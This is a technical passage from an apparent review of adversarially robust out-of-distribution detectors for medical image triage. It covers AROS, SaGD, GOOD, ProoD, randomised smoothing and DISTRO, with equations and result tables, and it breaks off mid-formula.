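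A hospital's own archive is a more promising source of outliers, since it contains scans from the same machines that show conditions outside the classifier's list. In the skin study of Guha Roy and colleagues, training on some rare conditions improved the detection of others. Nobody attacked that detector, but its outliers were both varied and close to the familiar images, two properties that outliers should have under RODEO's theory. Scans of other body parts would be an easy way to add variety, but they would do little to help the detector recognize a new disease in the body part it normally examines.

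Outlier mining could pick the most useful scans from such an archive, but only if the diagnoses are reliable. It selects the scans that the detector scores as most familiar, and these are also the most likely to be ordinary cases with a wrong or missing label. Training on them as outliers would teach the detector to reject ordinary patients, so a doctor should check the selected scans first.

Generated outliers could fill gaps where the archive has too few rare cases. To generate them, RODEO needs only the familiar images and their class names. However, its standard descriptions, such as cracks, holes and scratches, suit damaged objects better than diseased organs, and its diffusion model and CLIP were trained mainly on general images. A radiologist would need to write better descriptions and check that the generated images do not show healthy anatomy. Blending scans with ImageNet photographs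 is simpler. Under attack, it gave AUROCs of 53.1% on the second MRI collection and 50.2% on the COVID-19 images, but only 20.6% on head CT and 10.8% on the first MRI set.

Whichever outliers the hospital chooses for training, it should keep some diseases out and use them for testing. If the same diseases appear in both, the test measures how well the detector recognises diseases it was trained on. An attacker who can choose which scan to submit will look for a kind that the training did not cover, so the hospital should report the result for each held-out disease separately and give the most weight to the worst one.

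## Making features return to a stable point

AROS (adversarially robust OOD detection through stability) is trained without outlier images. Instead, Mirzaei and Mathis make artificial outliers from the features of familiar images. They also add a component meant to cancel an attacker's change inside the network. On near-OOD images under attack, AROS has more than twice the AUROC of ATD or RODEO, but that lead depends on how effective the attack's search was.

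### How AROS works

Training has four stages:

1. A classifier learns the familiar classes from images altered by ten steps of PGD. Removing its last layer leaves a feature extractor, which turns an image into a feature vector.
2. For each class, the program fits a bell curve to the features and draws random vectors from it. It keeps only very unlikely vectors, by default those less likely than 99.9% of the real training features. These become the artificial outliers, and there are about as many of them as familiar features.
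3. A neural differential equation learns to move features so that nearby starting points settle in the same place.
4. A final layer with two outputs learns to tell the familiar features from the artificial outliers. The probability it gives to "outlier" is the OOD score.

Only the first stage uses attacked images. Training on one graphics card took Mirzaei and Mathis 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet.

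### A disturbance that shrinks

An ordinary network changes its features in a fixed series of layers. A neural differential equation treats the feature vector as the starting state $z(0)$ of a moving system, and a small network $h$ gives the speed and direction of movement:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

A numerical solver computes how the features move until a fixed time, which is 5 in AROS, and passes their final state to the next layer.

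An equilibrium is a state $z^*$ where the movement stops, so $h(z^*) = 0$. It is stable in Lyapunov's sense if every path that starts close enough to it stays close. Formally, for every distance $r > 0$ there is a distance $s > 0$ such that a path starting within $s$ of $z^*$ never gets further than $r$ from it. If paths that start close enough also converge to $z^*$ over time, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

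For example, the equation $dz/dt = -2z$ has its equilibrium at 0 and the solution $z(t) = z(0)\,e^{-2t}$. If an attacker pushes the state from 0 to 0.5, the disturbance shrinks to 0.068 at time 1, 0.009 at time 2 and 0.00002 at time 5.

A detector needs at least two resting places, one for familiar and one for unfamiliar inputs. The equation $dz/dt = z - z^3$ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1. Let −1 mean familiar and 1 mean unfamiliar, and let an attacker try to disguise two unfamiliar scans:

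| Starting state | State after the attacker's change | Final state, no attack | Final state, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The system cancels the change to the first scan, even though that change is larger. The change of 0.2 to the second scan grows to a difference of 2 because that scan started close to the boundary at 0. Stability therefore protects inputs well inside their region but makes inputs near the boundary more vulnerable, and near-OOD scans are likely to be near the boundary.

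### The stability penalty

With many features, the behaviour near an equilibrium depends on the Jacobian matrix $J$. Its entry $J_{ij}$ measures how the speed of feature $i$ changes with feature $j$. Small disturbances die out if all eigenvalues of $J$ have negative real parts. AROS uses a condition that is easier to train for and that guarantees such eigenvalues, strict diagonal dominance with a negative diagonal:

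$$J_{ii} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |J_{ii}| > \sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}| \quad\text{for every } i.$$

The matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (0.5, −2) meets this condition, since 3 is greater than 1 and 2 is greater than 0.5. Its eigenvalues are about −3.4 and −1.6.

The training loss encourages this condition with penalties, an approach that AROS takes from SODEF, an earlier stabilised classifier. For a training feature $z$ with label $y$ (familiar or outlier), the loss is

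$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(z, y) + \gamma_1 \|h(z)\| + \gamma_2 \exp\Big(\sum_i J_{ii}\Big) + \gamma_3 \exp\Big(\sum_i \big(-|J_{ii}| + \sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}|\big)\Big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The $\gamma_1$ term keeps training features near an equilibrium, the $\gamma_2$ term pushes the diagonal entries below zero, and the $\gamma_3$ term makes each diagonal entry outweigh the other entries in its row. The weights $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are 1, 0.05 and 0.05. In the paper, the $\gamma_2$ term has a minus sign before the sum, which would reward positive entries and make the system unstable. This is probably a misprint, because Mirzaei and Mathis describe the term as pushing the entries below zero and report that the eigenvalues became negative during training.

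Even with the right sign, a low penalty does not guarantee stability. The condition must hold for every row, but the penalties add the rows together, so a row that satisfies it by a wide margin can offset one that violates it. Suppose $J$ has −10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sums inside the two exponentials are −9 and −11, so both penalties are almost zero. Yet a disturbance in the second feature grows, and if $J$ stays constant, it is about 148 times larger by time 5.

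The condition also can't hold everywhere. In one variable, $h$ falls through zero at each stable equilibrium, so it must rise somewhere between two of them. An attacker will try to move features into the region where $h$ rises.

### Keeping the two groups apart

If the stable points for familiar and unfamiliar features were close together, a small remaining disturbance could still change the detector's decision. Mirzaei and Mathis therefore use an orthogonal final layer, in which the weight vectors of the two outputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

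An orthogonal layer cannot enlarge the difference between two feature vectors. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a change of (0.1, 0) in the features changes the outputs by (0.06, −0.08), which also has length 0.1. Weights ten times as large would produce a change of length 1. An ordinary layer can use large weights to separate two nearby groups, but those weights also magnify the attacker's change. Since an orthogonal layer cannot use large weights, the differential equation has to move the groups apart.

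### Results under attack

The table gives AUROCs under a 1,000-step PGD attack on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The budget was 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for large ones. The last column shows the best of the eight other detectors in the main comparison.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | AROS, no attack | AROS, attack | Next best, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 80.1% | 37.8% (RODEO) |
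| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 67.0% | 29.0% (RODEO) |
| ImageNet, textures | 78.3% | 69.2% | 21.8% (ALOE) |
| Brain scans (ADNI) | 80.9% | 61.7% | 33.9% (ATD) |

The brain scans come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and each input was the middle slice of an MRI scan. The familiar group contained people with normal cognition and people who reported memory problems but scored normally on tests. The unfamiliar group had Alzheimer's disease or one of three grades of mild cognitive impairment. The detector had to recognise disease after training only on scans of people without it, which is a hard near-OOD task. Under attack, the detector scored an impaired patient's scan as more familiar than an unimpaired person's 38% of the time, compared with 19% without an attack.

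AROS has a smaller lead over SODEF, the method most similar to it, in another of the paper's comparisons. When Mirzaei and Mathis used SODEF as a detector with OpenMax, a score that leaves some probability for unknown classes, it reached 65.3% under attack on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. In the reverse task, SODEF reached 58.4% with the Mahalanobis distance. AROS is therefore 15 and 9 points ahead of SODEF, compared with 42 and 38 points ahead of the next-best detector in the earlier comparison. Most of its lead over ATD and RODEO comes with the stabilised differential equation, which SODEF already had.

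Mirzaei and Mathis also compared AROS with AdvRAD, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before scoring it. AdvRAD's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images was only 61.0% without an attack and 49.0% with one. Mirzaei and Mathis explain that a diffusion model trained on familiar images tends to make unfamiliar ones look familiar, which removes the difference used to detect them.

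### What the error rates would mean for a clinic

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, AROS had an FPR95 of 39.3% without an attack and 45.2% with one, while RODEO had 42.9% and 81.3%. In the hospital with 20 unfamiliar scans among 1,000 a day, AROS would miss about 8 of them without an attack and 9 with one, and RODEO would miss about 9 and 16. Without an attack, both would also send doctors 49 familiar scans a day. An attack would add little to AROS's misses, but AROS would miss two in five unfamiliar scans even without one. With the two datasets swapped, AROS's FPR95 was 54.2% without an attack and 67.8% with one, or about 11 and 14 missed scans a day.

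These rates come from photographs, and the paper reports only AUROC for the brain scans. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, AUROCs of 80.9% and 61.7% would correspond to an FPR95 of about 66% and 89%, so the hospital would miss about 13 and 18 of its 20 unfamiliar scans. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because the same calculation for the CIFAR test gives 49% and 67%, well above the measured rates. Even so, a clinic could not rely on this detector to decide which brain scans need a doctor.

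### Which parts matter

Mirzaei and Mathis replaced or added one component at a time:

| Version | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, no attack | Same, attack | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 67.0% |
| Classification loss only, no stability terms | 81.4% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| Feature extractor trained without attacks | 90.1% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
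| Random noise as artificial outliers | 85.3% | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Food photographs as additional outliers | 90.4% | 81.6% | 68.1% |

The stability terms matter most by far. It is unclear which of the three is responsible, since none of the reported settings switches off just one of them. Raising $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ together from 0.025 to 0.5 lowered the AUROC under attack only from 78.2% to 76.9%.

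Under attack, careful sampling of the outliers improves results over random noise by 3.6 points when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set and by 5.7 points when CIFAR-100 is. With this approach, a hospital could skip the search for suitable outlier images that RODEO and ATD require. A stronger feature extractor helps mainly on unaltered images. Using a vision transformer already adversarially trained on ImageNet, Mirzaei and Mathis measured 94.3% without an attack but 71.6% with one.

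### Stable features are not a proof about pixels

The theorems behind AROS describe how features behave when they start near a stable equilibrium. They do not limit how far a change of 8/255 in the pixels can move the features before the differential equation starts. Adversarial training usually reduces that movement but does not guarantee a limit. AROS's decisions are therefore not proven to hold under any perturbation budget, however small.

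The differential equation also takes only the feature vector as input. If an attacker can give an unfamiliar scan the same features as a familiar one, both scans end in the same state, no matter how stable the system is.

This gives reason to doubt one row of the table above, in which AROS kept an AUROC of 56.7% with a feature extractor trained without attacks. Such an extractor is easy to manipulate at 8/255. In the paper's tests, PGD lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary classifier from 88.5% to 4.3%, so it could usually bring unfamiliar features closer to a class centre than altered familiar ones. The stability terms may have helped AROS, but PGD may also have missed harmful changes because it had to compute its gradient through the differential equation. A tester could check by attacking the features directly, altering an unfamiliar image so that its features move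 towards those of a familiar one, and then submitting the altered image to AROS.

### Earlier stabilised networks

Gradient masking has been seen before in networks of this kind. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that starts with a differential equation and proved that this equation is Lyapunov stable (*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*). Without adversarial training, the classifier kept 62.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255, while an adversarially trained network of similar design kept 45.24%.

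They then looked for the cause and found it in the numerical solver. Some solvers move forward in equal time steps, while others choose each step from an estimate of their own error. In the second kind, a small change to the image also changes the steps, which disturbs the gradient that PGD follows. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a larger version of the classifier:

| Solver | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
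|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, equal steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, equal steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| DOPRI5, steps chosen by error | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |

Other attacks also broke the version with DOPRI5. The classifier's accuracy was 62.35% under PGD, but it fell to 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, and to 11.68% under SPSA, which needs no gradients. The adversarially trained network kept 39.77% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and 65.97% under SPSA. The proof of stability was correct, but it only guaranteed that some safe distance existed, and that distance could be far smaller than the attacker's budget.

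AROS uses a solver from the same family as DOPRI5 (fifth-order Runge–Kutta), but Mirzaei and Mathis do not state whether it adjusts its step size. Repeating their tests with a fixed step size would take little effort and show whether AROS has the same problem.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested defences that run an optimisation for each new image. None was significantly better than an ordinary fixed network, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect and slowed it down. AROS does not optimise anything for each image, but it too adds an iterative computation to a network that is already adversarially trained, so a tester should check whether the addition helps.

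### How hard AROS has been tested

AROS has passed more tests than the classifier of Huang and colleagues had when it looked robust. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AutoAttack reduced its AUROC to 78.9%, slightly below the 80.1% under PGD. Mirzaei and Mathis left out the parts of AutoAttack that need more than two classes but kept Square Attack, which uses no gradients. If AROS had looked robust only because its solver hid the gradient, Square Attack should have lowered the AUROC much further, given enough queries. Three transfer attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255 left AUROCs of 82.3% to 84.7%, while direct PGD with the same limit left 70.3%. This is also reassuring, because a direct attack should be stronger than a transfer attack.

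The AROS evaluation also included Adaptive AutoAttack, which reduced the AUROC to 76.4%. Despite its name, Adaptive AutoAttack is a general-purpose program, not an attack designed for AROS. It chooses better starting points and spends more steps on images that are easier to attack. An attack designed for AROS would target the features directly, use a fixed-step solver and try several losses. It could also transfer adversarial images from the version without stability terms, whose AUROC fell to 17.6%.

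No independent test of AROS seems to have appeared by December 2026. The published evidence makes complete gradient masking unlikely, but partial masking could still account for some of the 80.1%. ATOM looked almost perfectly robust until another group attacked it with more varied methods.

### Flattening the loss instead

A newer method also avoids outlier images but does not use a differential equation. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) starts from the observation that adversarial training makes the loss change sharply when the network's weights change slightly, so good features are hard to learn.

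The method, SaGD, therefore searches for weights around which the loss is flat. Suppose two networks both have zero loss, but a weight change of $w$ raises the loss to $100w^2$ in one and only $w^2$ in the other. A change of 0.1 raises the loss to 1 in the first network and 0.01 in the second, so SaGD would favor the second. At each training step, SaGD nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the pixels.

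SaGD also attacks the training images, using a method called Jitter that adds noise to the classifier's output while searching for a harmful change. The network arranges its features on the surface of a sphere, where each class gathers around its own direction. It also arranges them in a hyperbolic space, which has more room towards its edge and suits classes that form a hierarchy. The OOD score is the distance from an image's features to one of their nearest neighbours among the training features.

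Li and colleagues attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images with a budget of 8/255, mostly using ten steps. The table shows some of their results, averaged over six unfamiliar sets:

| Attack | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.77% | 22.46% | 87.26% | 50.89% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 92.99% | 37.19% | 86.78% | 52.51% |
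| PGD | 94.70% | 28.69% | 88.13% | 48.31% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.80% | 22.32% | 87.32% | 50.81% |

SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 averaged 94.83% over five attacks and a test with no attack, compared with 87.36% for ATD. These figures are higher than AROS's, but the attacks were probably much weaker. On CIFAR-100, detection was slightly better under PGD than with no attack, although an attacker who targets the OOD score should never do worse than by leaving the images unchanged. The one-step attack also did more damage than ten steps of PGD, which should be stronger.

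The likely explanation is that the attacks targeted the classifier's label. Li and colleagues used a standard attack toolbox and do not say that they adapted it to the OOD score. In their tests, the plain Mahalanobis distance on an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept an AUROC of 73.58% under PGD. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the distance itself with the same budget, though on a different network, and reduced its AUROC to 0.0%. SaGD kept 93.01% under AutoAttack and 94.50% under a 1,000-step version of PGD, but these longer attacks do not show whether the score is robust if they also targeted the label.

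The flat loss contributes little to the AUROC. Removing it lowered the CIFAR-10 average only from 94.83% to 94.48%, though the FPR95 rose from 27.68% to 32.35%. Removing the attacked training images lowered the AUROC much further, to 80.37%. Flattening the loss with respect to the weights doesn't necessarily flatten it with respect to the pixels, which are all an attacker can change.

SaGD was also not tested on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the hardest of the common comparisons, so its results cannot be compared with the 80.1% of AROS. A fair comparison would attack SaGD's distance score end to end on that pair. Until someone does this, a hospital has no good evidence that SaGD would detect a disguised scan.

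## Proving a limit on what an attacker can do

A proof of robustness covers every change within the attacker's budget, including changes nobody has tried. A failed attack does not give this guarantee, because a better attack may still succeed, as one did against ATOM.

The worst-case AUROC is the AUROC after an attacker has altered every OOD image to look as familiar as possible. There are too many possible changes to calculate it exactly, so researchers find limits above and below it. The adversarial AUROC is measured after the strongest attack they tried, and the worst case may be lower. The worst case cannot be lower than the guaranteed AUROC, which they calculate by proving an upper limit on the confidence an attacker can reach for each OOD image and assuming the attacker reaches every limit.

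Suppose an unfamiliar scan has a confidence of 30%. The best known attack raises it to 60%, and a proof shows that no change within the budget can raise it above 75%. A familiar scan with a confidence of 80% ranks correctly in both the adversarial and the guaranteed AUROC. A familiar scan with 70% ranks correctly only in the adversarial AUROC, because an undiscovered attack might raise the unfamiliar scan's confidence to 75%. Without a proof, the only safe limit is 100%, so the detector's guaranteed AUROC is 0%.

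### Following intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates such limits. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values the attacker could give it, then works out the resulting interval for every neuron, layer by layer.

A neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 2 and −1 normally outputs 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the first input between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is highest when the first input is high and the second is low, at 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. It is lowest in the opposite case, at 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Any attack within the budget therefore leaves the output between 0.5 and 1.1.

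For a whole layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, let $\underline{z}$ and $\bar{z}$ be the lower and upper limits of the inputs. The limits of the outputs are

$$\bar{z}' = \sigma(W_+\bar{z} + W_-\underline{z} + b), \qquad \underline{z}' = \sigma(W_+\underline{z} + W_-\bar{z} + b),$$

where $W_+$ contains only the positive weights, $W_-$ only the negative ones, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. This takes little more computation than running the network normally.

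The limits are always correct, but they become too wide as layers are added. Suppose a second neuron adds the same two inputs, so its output lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the next layer subtracts this output from the first neuron's. IBP puts the result between 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, but the true range is −0.2 to 0.4. To reach 0.6, the first input would have to be 0.6 for one neuron and 0.4 for the other at the same time. IBP does not account for this conflict, and in a deep network such errors build up until the limits are useless.

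### Training for a low limit

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) presents a classifier called GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), trained with IBP. A classifier's confidence depends only on how far the top logit exceeds the others. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1, a classifier with ten classes cannot have a confidence above $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or 23.2%. GOOD therefore uses IBP to compute an upper limit on each of the $K^2$ differences between pairs of logits, and training lowers the largest of these limits for each outlier. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way provably stays below 22.7% confidence on one photograph of a chimpanzee at a budget of 0.01.

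Some training outliers look so much like familiar images that a low limit on worst-case confidence is unrealistic. GOOD can therefore apply the worst-case penalty only to the easiest outliers in each batch and, for the rest, require low confidence only on the unaltered images. The table shows the effect of this choice with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and an attack budget of 0.01.

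| Share of outliers with the worst-case penalty | AUROC, no attack | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The classifier in the last row has the best guarantee but poor detection on unaltered images. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that their outliers still included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so the classifier could only become unconfident on all the outliers by losing confidence on familiar images too.

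Far-OOD images are much easier to detect with a guarantee. A GOOD model trained on house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% to 98.9% against three sets of photographs, at an attack budget of 0.03.

Because IBP's limits widen with depth, GOOD needs a fairly shallow network. On CIFAR-10, the GOOD models in the table classified about 90% of images correctly, compared with 95% for the deeper ResNet-18 that Meinke and colleagues used. The shallow design probably explains the gap, since an ordinary network in the GOOD study also reached only 90.1%. Training can also fail. When Meinke and colleagues ran the GOOD code on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

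### A small proven network beside an ordinary one

Meinke and colleagues avoid this problem with ProoD (provable out-of-distribution detector), which splits the work between two networks. An ordinary classifier of any depth names the class. A small network called the discriminator estimates the probability $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ that image $x$ is in-distribution. ProoD combines them as

$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}\mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big).$$

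If the discriminator considers the image familiar, the classifier's answer counts almost fully. Otherwise, every class gets a probability close to $1/K$.

Now suppose an attacker has complete control over the classifier and pushes $p(y\mid x,\text{in})$ to 1. Putting 1 into the formula gives the limit

$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max p(\text{in}\mid x') + \frac{1}{K},$$

where the maximum covers every altered image $x'$ within the budget. With ten classes, if IBP proves that $p(\text{in}\mid x')$ cannot exceed 0.2, the confidence cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. The limit depends only on the discriminator, so only the discriminator has to be shallow. It has five layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for a GOOD network.

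Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first. If $g(x)$ is its raw output, then $p(\text{in}\mid x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, and the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\big(1+e^{\bar{g}(z_s)}\big).$$

The first term raises $g$ on the $N$ unaltered familiar images $x_r$. The second lowers $\bar{g}$, the upper limit from IBP, around the $M$ outliers $z_s$. Training is more stable than with GOOD because it needs one limit per outlier instead of $K^2$. ProoD then freezes the discriminator and trains the classifier with outlier exposure. The discriminator matters when an attacker has fooled the classifier. On unaltered OOD images, the classifier is already unconfident, so ProoD detects them about as well as outlier exposure does.

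The discriminator also gives many familiar images a low $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, which hurts ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant $\Delta$ to $g$, but this loosens the proven limits. With $\Delta = 3$, the value they chose for CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.2 on $p(\text{in}\mid x')$ rises to 0.83, and the limit on confidence rises from 28% to 85%.

### Far from the training data

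ProoD also corrects the rising confidence of ReLU networks on extreme inputs. The discriminator's last layer computes $g$ as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant. ReLU activations are never negative, and ProoD forces these weights to be negative, so larger activations can only lower $g$.

When an image moves outwards along a straight line, the activations eventually grow in proportion to the distance $\alpha$. For example, if the activations are $0.3\alpha$ and $0.1\alpha$, their weights are −1 and −2, and the constant is 3, the output is $g = 3 - 0.5\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10$, $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is 12%, and ten-class confidence is at most 21%. At $\alpha = 50$, the maximum confidence is practically 10%, an equal share for each class. The proof requires at least one activation to grow along the line. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions that would keep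 $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ high, but it fell towards zero in all 100 they found.

CCU (certified certain uncertainty), an earlier method, also ensures low confidence far from the training data, by adding a model of how densely that data fills each region. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found its guarantees useless against small pixel changes to ordinary images, where its guaranteed AUROC was 0% in every test.

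### What ProoD guarantees

In the following results, the attacker alters only the OOD images, with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The animal photographs come from ImageNet and show nine types.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, no attack | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
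| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0% | 23.1% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 98.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Animals | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Animals | Cars | 99.9% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Animals | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

ProoD provides its guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy. It classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network. The guarantees are weak, though. A detector that ignored the image and drew its score at random would have an AUROC of 50% that no attacker could lower. ProoD's guarantee against SVHN is only three points higher, and its guarantees on CIFAR-100 are far worse. ProoD's advantage over a random score is that it also detects unaltered images well.

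The adjustment $\Delta$, which is 5 for CIFAR-100, probably explains much of the poor result there. It raises a limit of 0.2 on $p(\text{in}\mid x')$ to 0.97, so an attacked image can outrank all but the highest-scoring familiar ones. Without $\Delta$ or the classifier, the discriminator has a guaranteed AUROC of 58.2% against SVHN, compared with 19.7% for the full system, but it reaches only 61.0% on unaltered images, compared with 91.5%.

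In the table, the adversarial and guaranteed figures are less than one point apart, so a stronger attack could do little more damage and a better proof could raise the guarantee only slightly. The gap was much wider when Meinke and colleagues attached the discriminator to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Against CIFAR-100, its adversarial AUROC was 75.6% and its guaranteed AUROC was 14.3%. A hospital that looked only at guarantees would prefer the ordinary version of ProoD, which has a guaranteed AUROC of 46.1%. But an attack has already reduced that version's AUROC to 46.8%, so its worst case is known to be poor. The adversarially trained version may well be more robust in practice, but nobody can prove it, and it classifies only 87.35% of images correctly.

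### Guarantees at a fixed threshold

Meinke and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed FPR95, the largest share of OOD images that an attacker could get accepted at the usual threshold. They conclude that no method at the time, including ProoD, could provide a useful limit on it, though their results for the discriminator alone are a partial exception. The table shows FPR95 with animals as the familiar images.

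| Unfamiliar images | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone, no attack | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 18.5% | 100.0% | 59.2% | 65.2% |
| Cars | 0.0% | 100.0% | 51.7% | 63.7% |
| Aircraft | 0.5% | 100.0% | 51.0% | 67.8% |

Suppose the detectors performed as well on the hospital's 20 unfamiliar scans a day as they did on the aircraft. ProoD would miss almost none of the scans on an ordinary day, but an attacker could get all 20 accepted. The discriminator alone would miss about 10 on an ordinary day and at most about 14 under attack. If the hospital ran both and referred any scan that either one flagged, it would miss almost none on an ordinary day and at most about 14 under attack, but it might flag up to 10% of familiar scans instead of 5%.

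A hospital that has bought an already trained classifier can add a discriminator to it, because the two networks can be trained separately. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, training the networks separately lowered the guaranteed AUROC only from 46.1% to 44.7%. Training the discriminator took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card for CIFAR images and 44 hours for the larger animal photographs.

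### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing can prove such a limit for a network of any size. Like ROSS, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, but it averages the network's outputs instead of taking their median. A small change to the image moves all the noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new sets of copies mostly overlap, so the average cannot change much, whichever network is used.

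Let $p$ be the average probability of the top class and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If $p$ is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier provably keeps its answer for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Length is again the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.12$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.12 × 1.28 = 0.154.

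This is a much smaller budget than it looks, because changing each of $d$ pixel values by ε gives a change of length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A radius of 0.154 therefore covers a change of only 0.7/255 to every pixel value in a 32-by-32 colour image, and less than a tenth of one brightness level in a 512-by-512 CT slice. The same problem arises in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), where each input has only about 15 to 25 features that the attacker can change, yet a radius of 0.05 covers changes of only 0.010 to 0.013 per feature.

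More noise increases the radius, but it can also make the classifier less accurate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that proven accuracy drops sharply if the network was not trained on noisy images. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) describes another difficulty for anomaly detection, which is that strong noise can hide the anomaly itself. A small nodule on a CT slice could disappear in the same way.

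### Removing the noise first

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) added a denoiser to ProoD to create DISTRO. DISTRO adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it before the image reaches the classifier. It denoises in a single step because repeated denoising could add details that weren't in the original image. ProoD's discriminator still receives the original image, so ProoD's proof still applies.

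The table compares the two methods' results on CIFAR-10, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets, with a budget of 0.01. Franco and colleagues first used models published by other researchers, then retrained all methods with the same network design.

| Method | AUROC, no attack | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | FPR95 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD, published model | 98.72% | 64.22% | 59.56% | 86.49% |
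| DISTRO, published models | 98.72% | 83.24% | 59.53% | 34.56% |
| ProoD, retrained | 96.91% | 64.61% | 63.44% | 78.22% |
| DISTRO, retrained | 96.80% | 71.70% | 59.86% | 67.59% |

With the published models, the denoiser raised the adversarial AUROC by 19 points but left the guarantee unchanged, so none of the improvement is proven. After retraining, the improvement was only 7 points. The random noise also makes the gradient less reliable, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that this makes standard attacks much less effective. An attack that averages over the noise might lower these figures.

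The denoiser helps more clearly on familiar images. When AutoAttack altered them by 2/255 to cause misclassification, ProoD classified 2.69% correctly and DISTRO 73.34%. At 8/255, DISTRO's accuracy fell to 27.14%.

### Where the smoothing bound stops working

Franco and colleagues also proposed a smoothing bound on confidence that works for any classifier. If $p$ is above 0.5, the highest class probability of the smoothed classifier after any change shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is at most

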